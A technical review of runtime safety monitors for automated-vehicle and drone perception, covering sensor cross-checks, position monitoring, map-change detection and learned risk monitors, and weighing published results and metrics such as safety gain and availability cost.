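A car may have several faults, some of which have nothing to do with the mismatch. *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that leaves such faults out. In its example, one switch controls three lights in a room, and the monitored property is that lights 1 and 2 are on whenever the switch is on. If the switch is on but only light 2 is lit, ordinary diagnosis concludes that lights 1 and 3 are broken. Only the fault in light 1 explains the violation, because light 3 is not part of the property.

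The method starts from a logical model of how each component behaves when it works. It finds the sets of faults that fit the observations, then removes some faults from a set and tests whether the violation would still follow. If it would, the removed faults were irrelevant to the violation. Removing the fault in light 3 contradicts the observation that this light is off, so the method may ignore some observations during the test.

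Bozzano and colleagues tried this on models of household circuits and of generators that supply several power lines. Their method removed irrelevant faults from 24–65% of the ordinary diagnoses for the circuits and 76–80% of those for the generators. Preparing a model took up to 21 minutes, but each diagnosis then took at most 0.04 seconds, which is fast enough to use during a drive.

For a map mismatch, the method could rule out a broken rear radar but keep a frozen camera image as a possible cause. It assumes that the property holds whenever nothing is faulty, so engineers would have to model roadworks and parked lorries as "faults" too. If they left out snow, the method would attribute a mismatch caused by snow to one of the causes in the model. The researchers have not yet extended it to properties that involve time, such as a low Dice coefficient for several frames in a row, or to common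 causes, such as glare that spoils both the prediction and the position.

### Comparing every sensor with a prediction

In their safety case templates, Bloomfield and colleagues describe another way to attribute errors. The car maintains a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what each sensor should report next. If one sensor or a related group, such as all the front cameras, departs from the prediction, the software treats this as a sensor error and updates the model from the other sensors. If the error persists, it may have an external cause, such as a low sun. If many sensors depart from the prediction, the world has probably changed in a way the model did not predict, so the software revises the model.

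How far to trust a sensor depends on its record. An unexpected output from a neural network may count as a sensor error, while an equally unexpected output from a conventional sensor with years of reliable service may justify changing the model.

Counting how many sensors disagree with the model can mislead when the vehicle's estimated position is wrong. If the model takes its road layout from the map, a position error makes its predictions wrong for the cameras, the laser scanner and the radar at once, just as a changed street would. The software should therefore check whether the predictions are all off by the same shift before it concludes that the street has changed.

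Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. If half of each sensor's misses instead came from a cause that affected all five at once, the vote would detect only about 95%. Rain tends to cause different errors in different sensors, which a comparison can reveal, but all the sensors may miss a type of object that was absent from their training data.

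The templates also let the software keep more than one model while the evidence is unclear, such as one in which an object is a bicycle and another in which it is a pedestrian. The car then chooses an action that is acceptably safe in all of them, as with the move into the left lane at the roadworks.

### Monitoring the position

Both the map check and its diagnosis depend on the position estimate, which can fail by accident or through an attack. *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, by Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, describes a monitor for this estimate from VAIPOSA, a project funded by the European Space Agency. The system calculates the position from satellite signals about once per second. It also tracks the car's movement five times per second, using neural networks to match features in images from two cameras. The *safety cage* determines how far each source can be trusted,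 and a filter combines them.

For the satellite position, the cage monitors a *protection level*, the radius of a circle that the true position should have only a two-in-a-billion chance of falling outside. If this radius exceeds a threshold based on the width of the road, the cage blocks the satellite position. It blocks the camera-based estimate if an image stays frozen for two seconds or a camera does not respond for ten seconds. In low light, it switches to software better suited to dark images. If it has blocked both sources, it sends a critical alarm to the vehicle's controller.

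A source that passes these tests gets a weight between 0 and 1. The satellite weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x + 1.5)))

where x is minus the current protection level divided by its recent average, and k sets how steeply the weight changes. The weight falls to one half when the protection level reaches 1.5 times its recent average. For the cameras, the cage calculates weights from the number of image features, the time needed to extract them and the uncertainty of the estimated movement, and uses the lowest of the three. Because each measure is relative to recent values, a slow deterioration may barely change the weights. In the case of the satellite position, the fixed threshold still provides a limit.

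Gomez and colleagues tested the system in 360 drives in the Carla simulator. Each drive included one fault, either a loss of visible satellites or a black or frozen camera image. The table gives the root-mean-square position error per drive, a measure that large errors dominate.

| Configuration | Median drive | Average | Worst drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cage | 4.9 m | 8.5 m | 84 m |
| Both sources with fixed weights | 6.1 m | 23.4 m | 660 m |
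| Satellites only | 20.1 m | 62.7 m | 3,140 m |
| Cameras only | 16.2 m | 68.3 m | 1,094 m |

The cage mainly prevented extreme errors. At a typical moment of a typical drive, the error was about 1.5 metres with the cage and 1.6 metres with fixed weights. The researchers tuned the cage on some of the test scenarios, so it may perform worse in new ones. They also acknowledge that simulation does not capture all the ways real hardware degrades.

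A position that the cage accepts may still be too inaccurate for the map check. On a seven-metre road, a protection level of six metres could pass, but a sideways error of two metres is enough to make a correct prediction look wrong. Developers would need a much stricter threshold for comparing road outlines.

The tests also do not rule out *spoofing*, in which an attacker sends false signals. Jamming, in which an attacker drowns out the signals, resembles losing satellites, but spoofing can produce a wrong position with many apparent satellites and a small protection level. None of Gomez and colleagues' thresholds and weights compares the two position sources directly. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* compares lane distances, which could reveal a false sideways shift but not a shift along a straight road.

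### Detecting changes in the map

If the position is reliable and several sensors agree with the camera, the map is the most likely cause of the disagreement. *SceneEdited* (2025), a benchmark for updating city maps, provides an outdated three-dimensional map and current images with known locations, from which software must produce a map that matches the present scene. The software can do this in one step, or first mark the places that have changed and then update only those. The benchmark scores the result by its geometric distance from the true scene. Since the locations are given, a good score does not show that a method can distinguish a changed street from a wrong position.

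*RTMap* describes a system that jointly estimates the car's position and detects map changes. It also estimates the uncertainty of each map element, so a poorly observed lane line can count for less than a clear one. Still, *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls reliable detection of every local change an open problem. Construction closed some roads on the campus in that study, and the researchers could not obtain a correct map of the area. Changed places therefore often lack a correct map for testing a detector.

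Combining reports from several cars can make up for a weak detector. In an invented example, one in 1,000 street sections has changed since the last survey. A passing car reports 60% of real changes and wrongly reports a change on 5% of unchanged sections. Each report multiplies the odds of a change by 0.6/0.05, or 12.

| Consecutive cars that report a change | Probability of a real change |
|---|---|
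| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 95% |

A single report should therefore not alter the map, although it may be a good reason for the next car to slow down. Collecting four reports of a real change takes about seven passes on average, which may take an hour on a main road but would take a week on a side street that one car visits each day. The calculation also assumes that the cars err independently, so it overstates the evidence from cars that share a network.

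### Responses and their costs

Antonante and colleagues leave the response to a fault for later work because it depends on the fault and the vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues list recovery actions that range from briefly correcting course, through slowing down and stopping temporarily, to abandoning the trip. The main options for a map mismatch are the following.

| Response | When it is suitable | Cost |
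|---|---|---|
| Ignore and record it | The mismatch is brief and no other sensor confirms it | A real error may go unanswered |
| Distrust one source | The evidence points to one source and others can replace it | Less redundancy for finding the next fault |
| Slow down | The cause is uncertain but the path ahead looks clear | Delay, and some risk from traffic behind |
| Ask for remote help | The car can wait safely | Delay, which grows when many cars ask at once |
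| Stop | No available path is safe under every remaining explanation | Blocked traffic, and a possible collision from behind |

If a car has three sources for the road layout and stops relying on one, comparing the remaining two can reveal another fault but not which source is wrong. The car should therefore not continue driving normally indefinitely.

Slowing down is useful even before the cause of the disagreement is known. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 14 metres from 30 km/h. A slower car also has more time to collect frames. But if most alarms are false, frequent slowing will irritate passengers and other drivers, so developers need to measure the false alarm rate before they choose this response.

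Remote help works well while requests are rare and unrelated. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, the service needs about 17 operators. If one event causes every car to ask ten times an hour, it needs about 167.

### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Waymo driverless taxis stood at intersections with their hazard lights on.

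Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains how requests for human confirmation added to the congestion. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm this. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some responses. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

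*Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) describes the cars' software as continuously comparing sensor readings with stored maps. Waymo does not say that such a comparison triggered the requests, so the event is not evidence that a map check failed. It does show that robotaxis can freeze when streets stop matching expectations in many places at once and the response depends on a shared service.

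Stopping also caused problems. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program automated vehicles to stop when they are unsure. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that evening that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park, which was better than stopping in an intersection. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company review of city records, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and about 60 cars that people had to remove by hand.

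Cyprus Mail reported that California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into the incident. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More remote operators would shorten the queue of requests, but better diagnosis would also reduce the number of requests. One dark traffic signal might be a broken lamp or a perception error, whereas hundreds of reports from the same district point to a power cut.

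Waymo chose to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Like a map, this information can become outdated. If power has returned to one intersection and glare hides its red light, a report of a regional outage could lead a car to treat that intersection as a four-way stop. The car would still need evidence from its own sensors that the signal is dark.

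## Checks for moving objects, which no map contains

Missing a pedestrian or vehicle is usually more dangerous than getting a road outline wrong, but maps don't show moving objects. Engineers can still compare a detection with its mapped surroundings, with another sensor's output or with earlier frames. They can also train a model to estimate from such data whether a collision is coming.

### Fit with the mapped surroundings

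Schmidt and colleagues at DLR, whose drone monitor compares streets and buildings with a map pixel by pixel, propose a different check for people and vehicles. Detectors attach a confidence value to each detection, but these values tend to be too high. The group would replace them with a plausibility score based on what is near the detected object.

The score uses an *ontology*, which here is a table of how likely one kind of object is to be near another. Software fills in most of the table before the flight by counting objects on a map of the region. For example, there might be a 95% chance of finding a street within three metres of a street light, but a 5% chance of finding a street light within three metres of a street. The map contains no people or vehicles, so engineers add their values by hand, such as 80% for a person on a pavement and 10% for a person on a building.

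During the flight, the software projects each detected object o onto the map. It looks up the value R(o, e) for every mapped entity e nearby, for instance within three metres, and averages the values above zero:

Plausibility(o) = Σ R(o, e) / (number of entities e with R(o, e) > 0)

Suppose the drone detects a person on a pavement beside a building. The pavement contributes 0.8 and the building 0.1, so the plausibility is (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45. The same person would score 0.8 in the middle of a wide pavement, even though a person next to a wall is no less likely to be real.

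The formula leaves out zeros, so if the engineers had set the building's value to 0 because they thought nobody could be there, the score for the person beside the wall would, oddly, rise from 0.45 to 0.8. In an open field with nothing mapped within three metres, the formula divides by zero. Schmidt and colleagues note that many other formulas are possible and call the hand-set values somewhat arbitrary. They have not yet tested the score on data.

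Even with better values, the score would measure how usual a place is for an object, not how likely the detection is to be right. In an invented example, a detector correctly reports 1,000 people on pavements and mistakes 200 bollards there for people. On roofs, it correctly reports 10 people and mistakes one chimney for a person. Its detections are right 83% of the time on pavements and 91% on roofs, yet the ontology gives the people on roofs a much lower score. A flight planner that treats a low score as "probably nobody" could route the drone over someone on a roof.

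A system that makes assumptions about where people will be can endanger them. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an automated Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing a street outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The investigators, quoted by Streetsblog (2019), found that the system's design did not allow for jaywalkers and that it never classified her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk there.

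A safer way to use the surroundings is to examine an object more closely when its score is low, while the planner continues to avoid it. This still does not protect a person the detector misses, because the software scores only detected objects.

### Agreement between a camera and a lidar

A second sensor may detect the person whom the first one misses. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe a monitor from Clausthal University of Technology that compares two lists of detected objects. One comes from a camera and the other from a lidar, which is a laser scanner. The monitor works in four steps:

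1. It calculates a region around the car, extending in the direction of travel, from the car's speed, steering angle, size, acceleration and braking.
2. It discards all detections outside this region.
3. It compares the class, distance, width and height of each camera detection with those of each lidar detection. Two detections match if every difference is below a limit that engineers have derived from a hazard analysis.
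4. If a detection still has no match when its time limit expires, the monitor reports that the lists are inconsistent.

The region keeps distant objects from causing alarms, but it must be large enough to include pedestrians who could reach the car's path before the car stops. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 3.3 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers five metres, so the region must extend about that far to either side of the car's path. The two sensors deliver data at different rates, so the time limit must be long enough for the slower one, but a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in every half second the monitor waits.

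Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a one-eighth-scale model car on a track in their laboratory. The car and all objects were stationary in the three scenarios.

| Scenario | Detected by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden dummy outside the region | Lidar only | Consistent |
| Wooden dummy inside the region | Lidar only | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the region | Both sensors | Consistent |

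All three results were as intended. The evaluation was qualitative, so it shows that the program follows its rules but does not give a detection or false alarm rate. The researchers left moving objects and the car's response to an alarm for later work.

The tests did not include a person whom both sensors miss. In that case, both lists are empty, and the monitor reports "consistent", as it would on an empty street. The test car's setup also made joint errors more likely than necessary. Both lists came from the same type of neural network, YOLO Nano, and the distances in both came from the lidar. If the lidar measured a pedestrian as too far away, both lists would place that person outside the region, and the monitor would discard both detections.

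### Checking only whether something is there

*Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier design from Intel Labs that does not need a second full detector. Its monitor checks only whether something solid is in the car's way, without identifying it. This is much easier than recognising a pedestrian, so the monitor can be more reliable than the detector, though it cannot replace the detector.

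The monitor starts with the lidar points closest to the road and works upwards. It treats neighbouring points as road surface as long as the slope between them stays below about five degrees. A steeper rise indicates an obstacle, unless the points are high enough for the car to drive underneath. The monitor gives each point an obstacle score between 0 and 1.

The design is hierarchical in that it uses learned models only for unclear cases. The monitor always keeps points with a score above 0.9. It keeps points between 0.5 and 0.9 only if two neural networks, one for lidar data and one for camera images, give them enough support. The networks can therefore add obstacles but cannot remove a clear one. The monitor then builds a grid of occupied cells from the points it kept and compares the grid with the detector's list.

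Buerkle and colleagues tested this on street recordings from Lyft, using PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data. They counted 3,046 objects on the road within 36 metres ahead of the car and 8.5 metres to the side. PointPillars reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, which the researchers varied.

| Configuration | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
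| Detector, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| Detector, threshold 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| Detector, threshold 0.1 | 18 | 224 |
| Monitor alone | 4 | 59 |
| Detector with threshold 0.5, plus monitor | 4 | 62 |

Adding the monitor worked much better than making the detector more sensitive. The monitor removed 86 of the 90 misses and added 53 false alarms. Lowering the detector's threshold to 0.1 added 215 false alarms and still left 18 misses. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector had missed a clearly visible cyclist. The four objects the monitor missed were all mostly hidden behind another vehicle, which it did detect.

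The monitor alone did about as well as the combination, but it cannot replace the detector. A grid of occupied cells does not distinguish a child from a bollard, and a car needs that distinction to predict whether an object may move into the road.

The false alarms came from overhanging branches, spray behind other cars and plants at the edge of the road. Buerkle and colleagues give a false alarm rate below 2%, but this is the share of reported obstacles that were false. Developers would need the number of false alarms per hour of driving to judge how often a car would brake for no reason. The evaluation also left out people on the pavement, who may be about to step into the road.

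The detector and the monitor used the same lidar. If the lidar receives no reflection from a person, neither has any data showing that the person is there. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend additional kinds of sensor for a real vehicle.

### Why more sensors help less than the arithmetic suggests

The 99.1% that Bloomfield and colleagues calculate for a majority vote of five sensors, each of which detects 90% of objects, is the sum of three probabilities:

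0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 ≈ 0.991

The terms are the probabilities that all five, exactly four, or exactly three sensors detect the object. Multiplying the individual probabilities is correct only if the sensors fail independently.

A *common cause failure* breaks this condition, and even a rare one substantially raises the vote's miss rate. Suppose one cause makes all five sensors miss 1% of objects. Each sensor still detects 90% overall, so only a tenth of its misses have a shared cause. The vote misses about 1.6% of objects instead of 0.9%. Adding sensors cannot bring this rate below 1%. With nine sensors, the vote would miss less than 0.1% of objects if the sensors were independent, but just over 1% with the common cause.

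For a monitor that compares two sensors, the important number is how often both miss the same object. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses the correlation ρ between the errors of two subsystems as a measure of their dependence. If each sensor misses a share p of objects, the definition of correlation gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

If each sensor misses 10% of objects and their misses are uncorrelated, both sensors miss 1% of objects. With a correlation of 0.3, they both miss 3.7%. Comparing the sensors raises no alarm for objects that both miss.

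Researchers disagree about how serious this is for different kinds of sensor. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that it is reasonable to assume sensor errors are approximately independent. Radar works well in bad weather but may respond to irrelevant metal objects, whereas a camera works less well in bad weather but does not have this problem with metal. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but the camera may miss an object while the lidar may report a ghost (a false object caused by reflections from droplets). A ghost does not hide a pedestrian, but it would cause false alarms in a monitor that compares the two sensors.

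*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts this reasoning for isolated conditions, such as a camera blinded by the sun, but lists other faults for which independence can fail. Software may freeze or delay the data before the system combines them, and bad weather may coincide with a worn or displaced sensor. The resulting errors can look like ordinary clutter in the scene.

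Developers can check whether a particular car's sensors miss people independently by counting joint misses in labelled recordings, but only if joint misses are fairly common. If each of two sensors missed one person in 10,000 and the misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. The 2017 paper relies on independence because a direct test would take more than a billion hours of driving. The assumption is therefore both most important and hardest to check when the sensors are very good.

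### Consistency over time

Engineers can write the comparison of successive frames, which Burton and colleagues proposed, as a precise rule. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks rules of this kind while a car drives. It uses a temporal logic that can refer to the objects in each frame, their classes and the boxes around them. One of its rules is:

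∀ id₁: (P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ inside(id₁)) ⇒ ● ∃ id₂: (id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7)

P is the detector's confidence, "inside" means the object is not close to the edge of the image, and ● means "in the previous frame". In words, if the detector reports an object away from the edge of the image with a confidence above 0.8, it must have reported the same object in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. Without the edge condition, there would be an alarm whenever somebody entered the camera's view.

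The rule compares objects in the current frame with earlier frames, so it gives an alarm for a gap in detection only after the object reappears. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in frames 1 to 3, misses them in frames 4 to 8 and finds them again in frame 9. The rule applies only to objects in the current frame, so it holds during the gap and is violated in frame 9. Engineers could instead require every confident detection to have a match in the next frame. PerceMon can evaluate such a rule with a one-frame delay, so the alarm would come when frame 4 arrived. Neither version gives an alarm for a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame.

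Both versions also cause false alarms when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and reappears. They also depend on the *tracker*, the software that decides which detections in successive frames are the same object. If the tracker gives a continuously visible person a new identity, the person counts as a new object and the rule fails.

A second rule requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%, because a sudden jump suggests that the tracker has confused two objects. However, the printed formula only requires the previous frame to contain some object for which "if it is the same object, the boxes overlap" is true. Any different object satisfies that condition, so the rule can fail only when the previous frame contains no other object. Changing the condition to "it is the same object and the boxes overlap" would correct the formula. Such mistakes are easy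 to make, so engineers should test a rule on recordings that clearly violate it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the tool in the Carla simulator, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. They measured computing time but not how many detection errors the rules found. The first rule took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and about half a millisecond with ten, which is fast enough for a car.

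Such a check could have helped in the Tempe crash. Radar detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019), but the software then changed its classification of her several times. PerceMon's logic can express the rule that an object must keep its class from one frame to the next. If the tracker had kept treating her as one object, each change would have violated this rule and raised an alarm. The car could then have slowed for an object of unknown type in its path, even though the alarm would not have shown which class was right.

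All of these checks compare one output with another. When a driving model writes out its reasoning, engineers can also compare that reasoning with the planned trajectory.

### Learning to predict a violation

Instead of choosing a rule, developers can use a monitor that learns which situations tend to end badly. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for agents controlled by language models. The researchers also tested it on Apollo, which does not use a language model.

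Engineers choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "a yellow light is ahead" and "the car has stopped". Each combination of answers is one state. The software counts how often one state follows another in recorded drives and uses these frequencies to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. For rules with a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, the model also includes a countdown. During a drive, the monitor calculates the probability that the car will never reach a forbidden state and raises an alarm if this probability falls below a threshold.

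For example, suppose that each cycle, a car close to a slow vehicle has a 0.2% chance of hitting it, a 0.8% chance of returning to a safe distance for good and a 99% chance of staying in the same state. The probability of an eventual collision is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%, so the car has an 80% chance of staying safe. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor would not raise an alarm until a collision was more than 70% likely.

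Wang and colleagues trained a model on 30 simulated drives for each of seven scenarios that led to a collision or a traffic violation. They also ran the monitor on drives without violations to measure false alarms.

| Threshold | False alarm rate on safe drives | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s |
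| 0.7 | 100% | 0.8 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s |

The monitor gave a warning before every violation. But at a threshold of 0.7 it also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so a warning 38.7 seconds before a violation did not help distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. Only the threshold of 0.3 is usable, and at that setting the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios, including one of the two that ended in a collision.

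Thirty drives is also a small sample for this method. In Apollo, the state stays the same in more than 99.9% of cycles, so the recordings contain few of the changes that matter. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 drives to be 95% confident that the estimated probability was within 10 percentage points of the true one. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the chosen conditions capture everything relevant to what happens next.

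Interventions can also keep a robot from completing its tasks. In a separate test with a simulated household robot, the strictest setting stopped the robot whenever the predicted probability of staying safe fell below 90%. Unsafe outcomes fell from 40.6% to 2.6% of tasks, but completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 10.4%.

*EvoEye* trains a small neural network as a monitor, using collisions recorded in a simulator. It labels every frame in the three seconds before a collision as unsafe, and the network learns to recognise these frames from the messages that Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules produced over the last five frames, or a quarter of a second.

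The researchers simulated 12 hours of driving in each of two situations. In one, vehicles cut in on a highway, and in the other, the car crosses an intersection without a protected right of way. They used the first six hours for training and most of the rest for testing. All the other road users were vehicles, so the results do not show how well the monitor works for pedestrians.

With a threshold chosen to give a false alarm rate of 5% per frame, the monitor flagged 49% of the unsafe frames on the highway and 65% at the intersection. A conventional indicator, the time until two vehicles would collide at their current speeds, flagged none on the highway and 35% at the intersection. The monitor raised at least one alarm before all 25 highway collisions and 98 of the 99 intersection collisions. The median warning time was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the intersection.

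The false alarms make these figures less impressive. At 20 frames per second, a 5% false alarm rate means an average of one false alarm per second. The published precision figures imply that the monitor raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 highway drives without a collision and in 26 of the 33 such drives at the intersection. Requiring three alarms in a row still left false alarms in 39 of the 50 highway drives. The median highway warning, at 4.2 seconds, also began before the three-second window, in frames that counted as safe.

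*EvoEye* then runs new simulations, often close to the situations where the monitor was most wrong, and retrains the monitor on them. After six more hours, the monitor flagged 56% of the unsafe frames on the highway and 75% at the intersection. This worked better than using the same time for randomly chosen simulations.

### Why a learned risk estimate is still indirect

A monitor trained on real collisions uses the collision records only during training. On the road, it calculates a score from the driving system's messages, so it checks the target property only indirectly. Perception supplies most of the useful information, since a version of the *EvoEye* monitor that received only perception messages did nearly as well as the full one. ProbGuard's states also come from Apollo's own perception and localization.

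If Apollo misses a pedestrian in every frame, its messages may be the same as they would be on an empty street. Any monitor that depends only on those messages must then give both streets the same score. The most accurate score it can give is the average risk over all streets that produce those messages. If one in 100,000 of them contains an undetected pedestrian in the car's path, that score is at most 0.00001, which is far below any practical threshold. More training would make the estimate more accurate but could not help the monitor tell the two streets apart. The monitor can help only if the miss leaves some trace in the messages, such as a detection that flickers or a planned path that keeps changing.

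The learned relation also depends on how often collisions occur in the data. In the highway test, 3.8% of frames were unsafe, and about 22% of flagged frames preceded a collision, so an alarm multiplied the odds of a collision by about seven. If only one frame in 100,000 were unsafe, as might be true in ordinary traffic, the same alarm would raise the probability to about 0.007%, and nearly every alarm would be false. Developers would therefore have to reset the threshold using data from ordinary drives, and a threshold strict enough to avoid constant braking would also miss more collisions.

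## Measuring whether the monitor makes the system safer

A monitor can work exactly as its designers intended and still leave the car no safer. Developers have to answer three separate questions about it:

1. Does the monitor detect violations of its own property, such as a mismatch between the predicted road and the map?
2. Does the monitored property track the target property, so that a wrong road outline makes a missed pedestrian more likely?
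3. Does the whole system have fewer accidents with the monitor than without it, despite late alarms and unnecessary braking?

Each question needs its own test, because a monitor can do well on one and badly on the next.

### Coverage, false alarms, safety gain and availability cost

*Coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that a monitor detects and, where it can act, prevents. The *false alarm rate* is the share of safe moments in which the monitor raises an alarm. Neither measures how often the system fails, so a monitor with 90% coverage may prevent many accidents in one fleet and hardly any in another.

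Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that compare the whole system with and without the monitor. They give each test situation one score for safety and another for progress with the mission, and then compare the averages:

- *Safety gain* is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- *Residual hazard* is the safety score that perfect perception would achieve minus the score with the monitor.
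- *Availability cost* is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, so their sum must be the same for every monitor tested on the same system and data.

In the simplest version, each image is one situation and every perception error is equally dangerous. The safety gain is then the share of all images that contain an error and trigger an alarm. The residual hazard is the share with an error but no alarm, and the availability cost is the share with an alarm but no error. By this count, the map check in the invented example has a safety gain of 0.0041, a residual hazard of 0.0059 and an availability cost of 0.0198.

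The result depends heavily on what counts as a hazard. Guerin's group ran one scene 53 times in the Carla simulator, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare in the camera image. In the scene, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if a neural network detects the pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if a detection appears suddenly. The group scored the same monitor in two ways.

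| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76% of the frames with a detection error and raised few false alarms. However, it prevented only half of the accidents, which occurred in 15% of the runs without it, and it reduced the driving time by 80%.

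The two losses of availability differ so much because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so the car could lose most of the run's 220 frames to one early false alarm. A real car could set off again, so the 80% figure is probably too pessimistic. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the monitor look better at preventing accidents than it would be with a real braking distance.

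A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. In another test by the same group, a monitor checked possible emergency landing zones for a drone. If the monitor rejects every good zone, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when judged by how well it recognised unsafe zones. When the researchers compared the zones the drone finally chose, the gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212.

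### Comparing a monitor with random alarms

A monitor that rejects 40% of images at random will catch about 40% of the errors. Any useful monitor has to do better, so developers should compare the share of errors it catches with the share of images it rejects.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range the system was designed for. Another compares simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checks for unusual activity in the network's last layer before the output. Without a monitor, the network made an error in 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The shares below are calculated from the published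 safety gains and availability costs.

| Monitor | Share of images rejected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Network activity | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

The monitors for position and image properties did little better than chance. The network activity monitor caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images the network got right. Dario and colleagues call this loss of availability a critical limitation and consider current availability too low for safety-critical use.

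The researchers also tested the image property monitor on deliberately degraded images. With moderate blur, its residual hazard was zero because it rejected every image, at an availability cost of 0.579. That may be acceptable if such blur is rare, since a pilot can land without the system, but a car in traffic has no equally safe way to do without perception.

### Misperceptions and hazardous misperceptions

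Many perception errors are harmless, such as missing a parked car on the other side of the street, out of the vehicle's path. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) therefore distinguishes *hazardous misperceptions* from other *misperceptions*. In this study, a misperception occurs when the detector misses an object, and it is hazardous if the object is in the region directly ahead, where the vehicle could hit it.

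Their monitor learns rules that link the detector's errors to driving conditions, including the weather, the type of street, the time of day and the brightness and contrast of the image. The rules are *fuzzy*, so an image can belong to a group of conditions to varying degrees. The software found ten such groups in 6,127 street images and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One of the two consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. Engineers can read these rules and use them to decide where the car may drive, which they could not do with the weights of a neural network.

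The researchers excluded the two unreliable groups from the operational design domain and tested the monitor on the rest of a second set of images, about 2,280 in all. They compared it with several other monitors, including a random one and a small neural network.

| Monitor | Safety gain, all misperceptions | Availability cost, all misperceptions | Safety gain, hazardous only | Availability cost, hazardous only |
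|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy | 0.0175 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |

The fuzzy monitor raised an alarm for only 3.2% of the images. The detector had missed an object in 55% of these, compared with 41% of all images, so the alarms were somewhat informative. But the monitor caught only about 4% of the images with a misperception. It caught none of those with a hazardous misperception, so every alarm was false under that stricter definition.

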